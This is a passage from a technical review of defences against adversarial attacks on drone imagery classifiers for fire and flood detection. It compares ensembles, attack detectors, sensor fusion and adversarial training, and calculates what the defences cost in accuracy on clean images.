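so the label is still "fire". If the perturbation also works on the other two ResNets, the average drops to (3 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.80)/6, or about 0.41, and the label changes to "normal". Three transformers that all give the right answer can lose to three ResNets that are more confident in the wrong one.

The researchers tested the ensemble on ordinary aerial scenes and on radar images of vehicles and ships. They computed six kinds of attack on one member of the ensemble, either a ResNet-18 or a transformer. They considered an error rate below 30% good, and the ensemble achieved this in 15 of 24 cases for attacks computed on the ResNet and 14 of 24 for those computed on the transformer. Its lowest error rate was 9.52%, for FGSM on aerial scenes. In one radar test it did worse than the transformer alone.

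These are mostly transfer tests, because the attacker ignored five of the six networks. A white-box attacker would compute the gradient of the ensemble's average, which takes about six times as much computation per step but no new method. The fog attack described earlier already used three networks at once. The published results don't show that the ensemble would withstand such an attack.

Running six networks is also a burden for a drone. The tests ran on a desktop graphics card. The study acknowledges that its larger networks are less suitable for small devices and suggests lighter replacements. It also proposes switching the ensemble on only when an operator notices that the outputs are obviously wrong. That might work when there are many false alarms, but if the detector misses a fire, the operator sees no alarm and has no reason to switch the ensemble on.

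The same study also built an ensemble that detects attacks. Its best AUROC was 95.93%, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. The study gives no false-alarm rate, but if both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of attacks would mean rejecting about a fifth of clean images. Unlike Bouhlal and Brust, the researchers trained the detector to accept images with random noise as clean, which is sensible for cameras flying through smoke and rain.

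### Combining colour with infrared

Networks that use different sensors may be less likely to fail together. Savva and colleagues combined a colour detector and an infrared detector to find vehicles in drone imagery. Where two boxes overlapped by more than half, the infrared box replaced the colour one. Mean average precision rose from 39.87% with colour alone to 53.31% with both. Under random noise, colour alone scored 16.23% and the combination scored 20.89%, so the second sensor recovered only a little of the loss.

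The combining rule may be part of the reason. If an infrared box counts only where it overlaps a colour box, the combined system misses every vehicle that the colour detector misses. A fire service would probably want an alert whenever either sensor detects a fire. An attacker would then have to fool both sensors to hide a fire, but every false alarm from either sensor would also get through.

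## What robustness costs on ordinary images

Most of the images that a fire or flood detector processes will never be attacked, so a defence that makes the detector slightly worse on ordinary images can do more harm than good. In published tests, the effect of defences on scores for unattacked images ranges from a small gain to a loss of more than 18 points.

### The defences side by side

The table lists tests that measured performance with and without a defence, on both clean and attacked images. All scores are percentages, and they measure accuracy except in the last two rows, which use mIoU and the F-measure. Only the first row involves fires or floods. AID and UCM are collections of ordinary aerial scenes. The patches cover about 8% of the image.

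| Defence and task | Clean score, before → after | Score under attack, before → after | Attack | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, disaster classifier | 93.25 → 91.00 | 21.0 → 76.2 | PGD, 16/255, 30 steps | None |
| Adversarial training, AID | 91.73 → 84.87 | 3.97 → 45.93 | Patch | None (training: 50 → 314 s per epoch) |
| Two teachers, AID | 91.73 → 88.23 | 3.97 → 76.97 | Patch | None (training: 50 → 81 s per epoch) |
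| Two teachers, UCM | 88.09 → 90.95 | 15.83 → 81.83 | Patch | None (training: 32 → 38 s per epoch) |
| VisionGuard, AID | 87.14 → 70.86 | 0.00 → 63.01 | PGD | 0.2 s per tiny photo, 7.6 s per large one |
| Standard diffusion, AID | 87.14 → 71.15 | 0.00 → 65.91 | PGD | 4.7 s per tiny photo, 214 s per large one |
| Training only on perturbed images, street-scene maps | 51.18 → 32.68 | 0.00 → 21.82 | Worst of ten attacks | None |
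| DefenseNet (haze-removal version), outlining objects under cloud | 82.5 → 83.2 | 25.7 → 81.8 | Adversarial cloud | One extra network per image |

These rows differ in their images and attacks, so ranking them would be a mistake. Even for a single method, the loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the data. Rogannagari and Islam applied the same adversarial training to three sizes of ResNet on two larger datasets. Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 to 3.4 points on the aerial scenes of PatternNet, but by 5.7 to 12.7 points on the Sentinel-2 images of EuroSAT.

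Results on everyday photographs can also be misleading. Pikoulis and colleagues found that on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, VisionGuard lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points and adversarial training lowered it by 7.8. On aerial scenes, VisionGuard lowered it by 16.3 points. A team that relied on the CIFAR-10 figures might therefore choose the defence that loses more accuracy on its own images.

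Adversarial training slows training but not the trained network. In Rogannagari and Islam's tests, each pass through the images took 2 to 11 times as long as in ordinary training. The ratio was lowest for the smallest network on the smallest dataset, probably because fixed work such as loading images took up much of the time. Pikoulis and colleagues give no purifier times for aerial scenes, so the table shows their times on a Jetson Xavier NX for CIFAR-10 and high-resolution faces.

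### More missed fires behind a small average

The disaster classifier lost only 2.25 points of accuracy on clean images, but this average combines a gain on normal scenes with larger losses on fires and floods. The table gives Kose and Zhou's published clean-image results for each class, based on 100 test images per class.

| Class | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
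|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Flood | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Earthquake | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Normal | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Missed fires rose from 2 to 8 in 100 and missed floods from 2 to 9, but the number of normal scenes that set off an alarm fell from 19 to 13.

A fire labelled "earthquake" still raises an alert, so not every misclassified disaster goes unnoticed. Judging by the precision for the normal class, the number of disasters labelled "normal" rose from 2 to about 9 out of 300. The 9 is approximate because the published precisions account for only 398 of the 400 images. In the other 14 or so errors on disaster images, the model confused one kind of disaster with another.

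The defence also changed fire and flood detection in different ways. Fire recall fell but precision rose, and the F1 score for fire edged up from 0.90 to 0.91. It may simply be that the defended classifier reports fire less readily, in which case lowering the probability threshold for a fire alarm could recover some of the missed fires. For floods, recall and precision both fell, lowering F1 from 0.98 to 0.92, and changing the threshold can't restore both.

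All of these figures are rough because there are only 100 images per class. Two misses in 100 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 1% to 7%, eight with 4% to 15%, and nine with 5% to 16%. If the two classifiers were equally good and their errors independent, a gap as large as the one for fires would occur by chance about one time in ten, and a gap as large as the one for floods about one time in 17. For fires and floods together, misses rose from 4 to 17 in 200, which would happen by chance less than one time in 100. The rise in missed disasters is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and a second training run might divide it differently between fires and floods.

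*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) found that adversarial training also had uneven effects on hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light. In land-cover labelling, some classes became much more robust, while others remained far more vulnerable.

### How common attacks have to be

Whether a defence raises accuracy overall depends on how many images someone attacks. None of these studies works this out, but their published figures are enough for a simple calculation. Let p be the share of images under attack. An undefended detector with clean accuracy C₀ and robust accuracy R₀ has an expected accuracy of

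(1 − p) · C₀ + p · R₀

The same formula with C₁ and R₁ gives the expected accuracy of the defended detector. If the defence loses L = C₀ − C₁ on clean images and gains G = R₁ − R₀ under attack, the two detectors are equally accurate when (1 − p) · L = p · G, which gives

p = L / (L + G)

For the disaster classifier, the loss on ordinary images (L) is 2.25 points and the gain on attacked images (G) is 76.2 − 21.0 = 55.2 points, so the break-even share of attacked images is 2.25/57.45, or 3.9%. For VisionGuard it is 16.28/(16.28 + 63.01), or 20.5%. A drone that checks one image a second for eight hours processes 28,800 images. Someone would have to attack about 1,130 of them, equivalent to 19 minutes of flight, before the adversarially trained classifier's total gain exceeded its total loss. For VisionGuard, the attacks would have to cover over an hour and a half of flight.

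For the same patch attack on AID, the break-even share is 14.1% with adversarial training and 4.6% with two teachers. For the street-scene maps it is 46%, because the defence lowers mIoU on clean images almost as much as it raises mIoU on attacked ones.

The 3.9% break-even share is a rough estimate. The 2.25-point loss on clean images has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way, so the share could be anywhere from zero to about 10%. It also depends on the gain under attack, which a stronger attack might reduce. Halving that gain would raise the share to 7.5%.

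An operator can switch a purifier off, an advantage that the formula leaves out. The best attack detector for ships wrongly flagged 0.47% of clean images under FGSM. If VisionGuard ran only on images flagged by a detector with that error rate, its clean loss would shrink from 16.28 points to about 0.08, but it would help only when the detector caught the attack. The clean loss from adversarial training is built into the weights, although an operator with enough memory could keep both the original network and the adversarially trained one.

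### When a missed disaster costs more than a false alarm

Expected accuracy gives equal weight to a missed fire and a false alarm. It also depends on the mix of images, and three-quarters of Kose and Zhou's test images show disasters, a far higher share than a patrolling drone would record.

The next table repeats the calculation for Kose and Zhou's classifier with different weights, and gives the share of images that would have to be attacked before the defence did more good than harm. On clean images, the defence lowered average recall on the three disaster classes by 5 points and raised it on normal scenes by 6. Kose and Zhou did not publish class figures under attack, so the calculation uses an assumed gain of 55.2 points in every class.

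| One missed disaster counts as much as | 75% of images show disasters | 1% of images show disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 3.9% | Pays off without any attack |
| 10 false alarms | 7.8% | Pays off without any attack |
| 100 false alarms | 8.2% | Pays off without any attack |
| 1,000 false alarms | 8.3% | 6.8% |

With the test set's mix of images, giving more weight to missed disasters raises the break-even share until it levels off at roughly double. Changing the mix has a larger effect. If only 1% of images show a disaster, 10,000 clean images contain 100 disasters and 9,900 normal scenes. The defence then misses 5 more disasters but prevents 594 false alarms. Without an attacker, it is worth having only if one missed disaster is no worse than about 119 false alarms, and many fire services would probably consider it worse.

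An attacker is unlikely to choose images at random, though. Someone hiding a fire would alter only the images that show it, which might be a tiny share of the total. It is therefore more useful to compare the fires missed because of the defence on unaltered images with the fires detected because of it under attack. With a loss of 6 points in fire recall and the same assumed gain, the defence finds more fires overall only if attackers try to hide more than about one fire in ten (6/61.2).

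A different assumption about the gain can change this answer greatly. If the attack mostly makes the undefended classifier label normal scenes as disasters, as FGSM made the mining detector label forest as mining, it hides few disasters, so the defence has few to recover. If the defence recovered only 5 in every 100 attacked disasters, the break-even share for missed disasters would be 5/(5 + 5), or 50%. Class-by-class results under attack would therefore be more useful to a fire service than a more precise figure for overall accuracy.

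### Is the cost unavoidable?

Researchers disagree about whether making a model robust must reduce its accuracy on clean images. Some argue that the trade-off is inherent in the data, and others that it comes from too little data or from inadequate networks and training methods.

The argument that robustness inherently reduces accuracy on ordinary images is based on a theorem by Tsipras and colleagues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, for some kinds of data, a classifier can be very accurate by combining many weak clues, but any robust classifier has to ignore those clues and is therefore less accurate.

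Suppose, for example, that thin smoke raises each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.03 standard deviations, that clear air lowers each by the same amount, and that the values otherwise vary independently. The sign of one pixel value is then right only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 varies 100 times less, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each value by 0.06 standard deviations can make the smoky values look exactly like clear ones, and the clear values like smoky ones. No classifier can detect that swap from these values, however large its network or training set. If the only other clue is a visible flame, and relying on it is right 90% of the time, a robust classifier is 90% accurate on ordinary images, almost 10 points below one that uses the average.

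Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, make the case on the other side. They compare a robust classifier with the ideal one, which always picks the more probable class, and measure how far apart the two decision boundaries can be. For classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary, and under some conditions on the data, they prove that the distance is at most

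C · √ε, or C · ε if the ideal boundary is smooth

where C is a constant that depends on the data. A small perturbation budget therefore moves the boundary only a little. They contrast this with earlier results for simple classifiers. Nakkiran, for example, found a problem in which every linear classifier obeys

robust error + (ordinary error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive γ. If γ were 0.5, a linear classifier with an ordinary error of 1% would be wrong at least 90% of the time under attack. Nakkiran concluded that the fault lay in the simplicity of the classifiers rather than in robust training.

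The smoke example and the new theorem are compatible because the theorem is most informative when the perturbation budget is small compared with the differences that matter, and in the example the budget is as large as the difference between smoke and clear air. Also, a small shift in the decision boundary has little effect on accuracy only if few images lie close to it.

The theorem offers little practical reassurance to a team with a few thousand images. Its version for limited data requires on the order of (1/ε)^(C′d) examples, where d is the number of pixel values and C′ is between 1.5 and 3. With ε = 4/255 and C′ = 2, images with two pixel values would need about 16 million examples, and images with ten would need about 10³⁶. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so the practical requirement may be much lower. Kose and Zhou had 3,200 training images of 150,528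 values each. The constant C can also grow in proportion to the number of pixel values.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design and finds that adversarial training still substantially reduces accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, robust models reach 50% to 84% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary model reaches 93.58%. But 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no additional training data, so these figures are little guide to how far more data could close the gap.

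Better training methods have slightly reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, a 2025 paper on adversarial training, reports a method that improved on both of the previous best method's CIFAR-10 scores, raising clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.63% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.00%. Adding a stronger attack to the older method's training lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2. By the break-even formula, that change would be worthwhile only if someone attacked about 96% of all images. *Generalist++* (2025) tries to reduce the conflict between clean and robust accuracy by training a separate network for each.

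Extra data may help more. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that additional unlabelled images have improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy. In the aerial tests, the only training defence in the table that raised clean accuracy was the two-teacher method on UCM, which has just 2,100 images. Its teachers were trained on more than 30,000 PatternNet images, and this extra data probably explains the gain better than robustness does. On the larger AID dataset, the same method lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points.

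Training on more ordinary images does not by itself make a network robust. In the aerial segmentation tests of *Demotivate adversarial defense in remote sensing*, a network trained with additional data coped better with new places, but attacks still lowered its IoU by about 10%. Adversarial training reduced the average loss under attack from 12.5% to 6%. It lowered IoU on clean images from 74% to 72% on one dataset but raised it from 58% to 62% on another from a different place, so whether adversarial training lowers or raises IoU on ordinary images can depend on where the images come from.

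Better data and methods can probably reduce the loss of accuracy on ordinary images most when the signal is strong, as with a bright flame or a wide flood, and least with thin smoke.

A defence that barely lowers accuracy on clean images may also give little protection, as with DDC-AT on street scenes. In the hyperspectral tests, a variant of adversarial training designed for remote sensing was sometimes more accurate on clean images than the standard method, but it was less robust under strong attacks.
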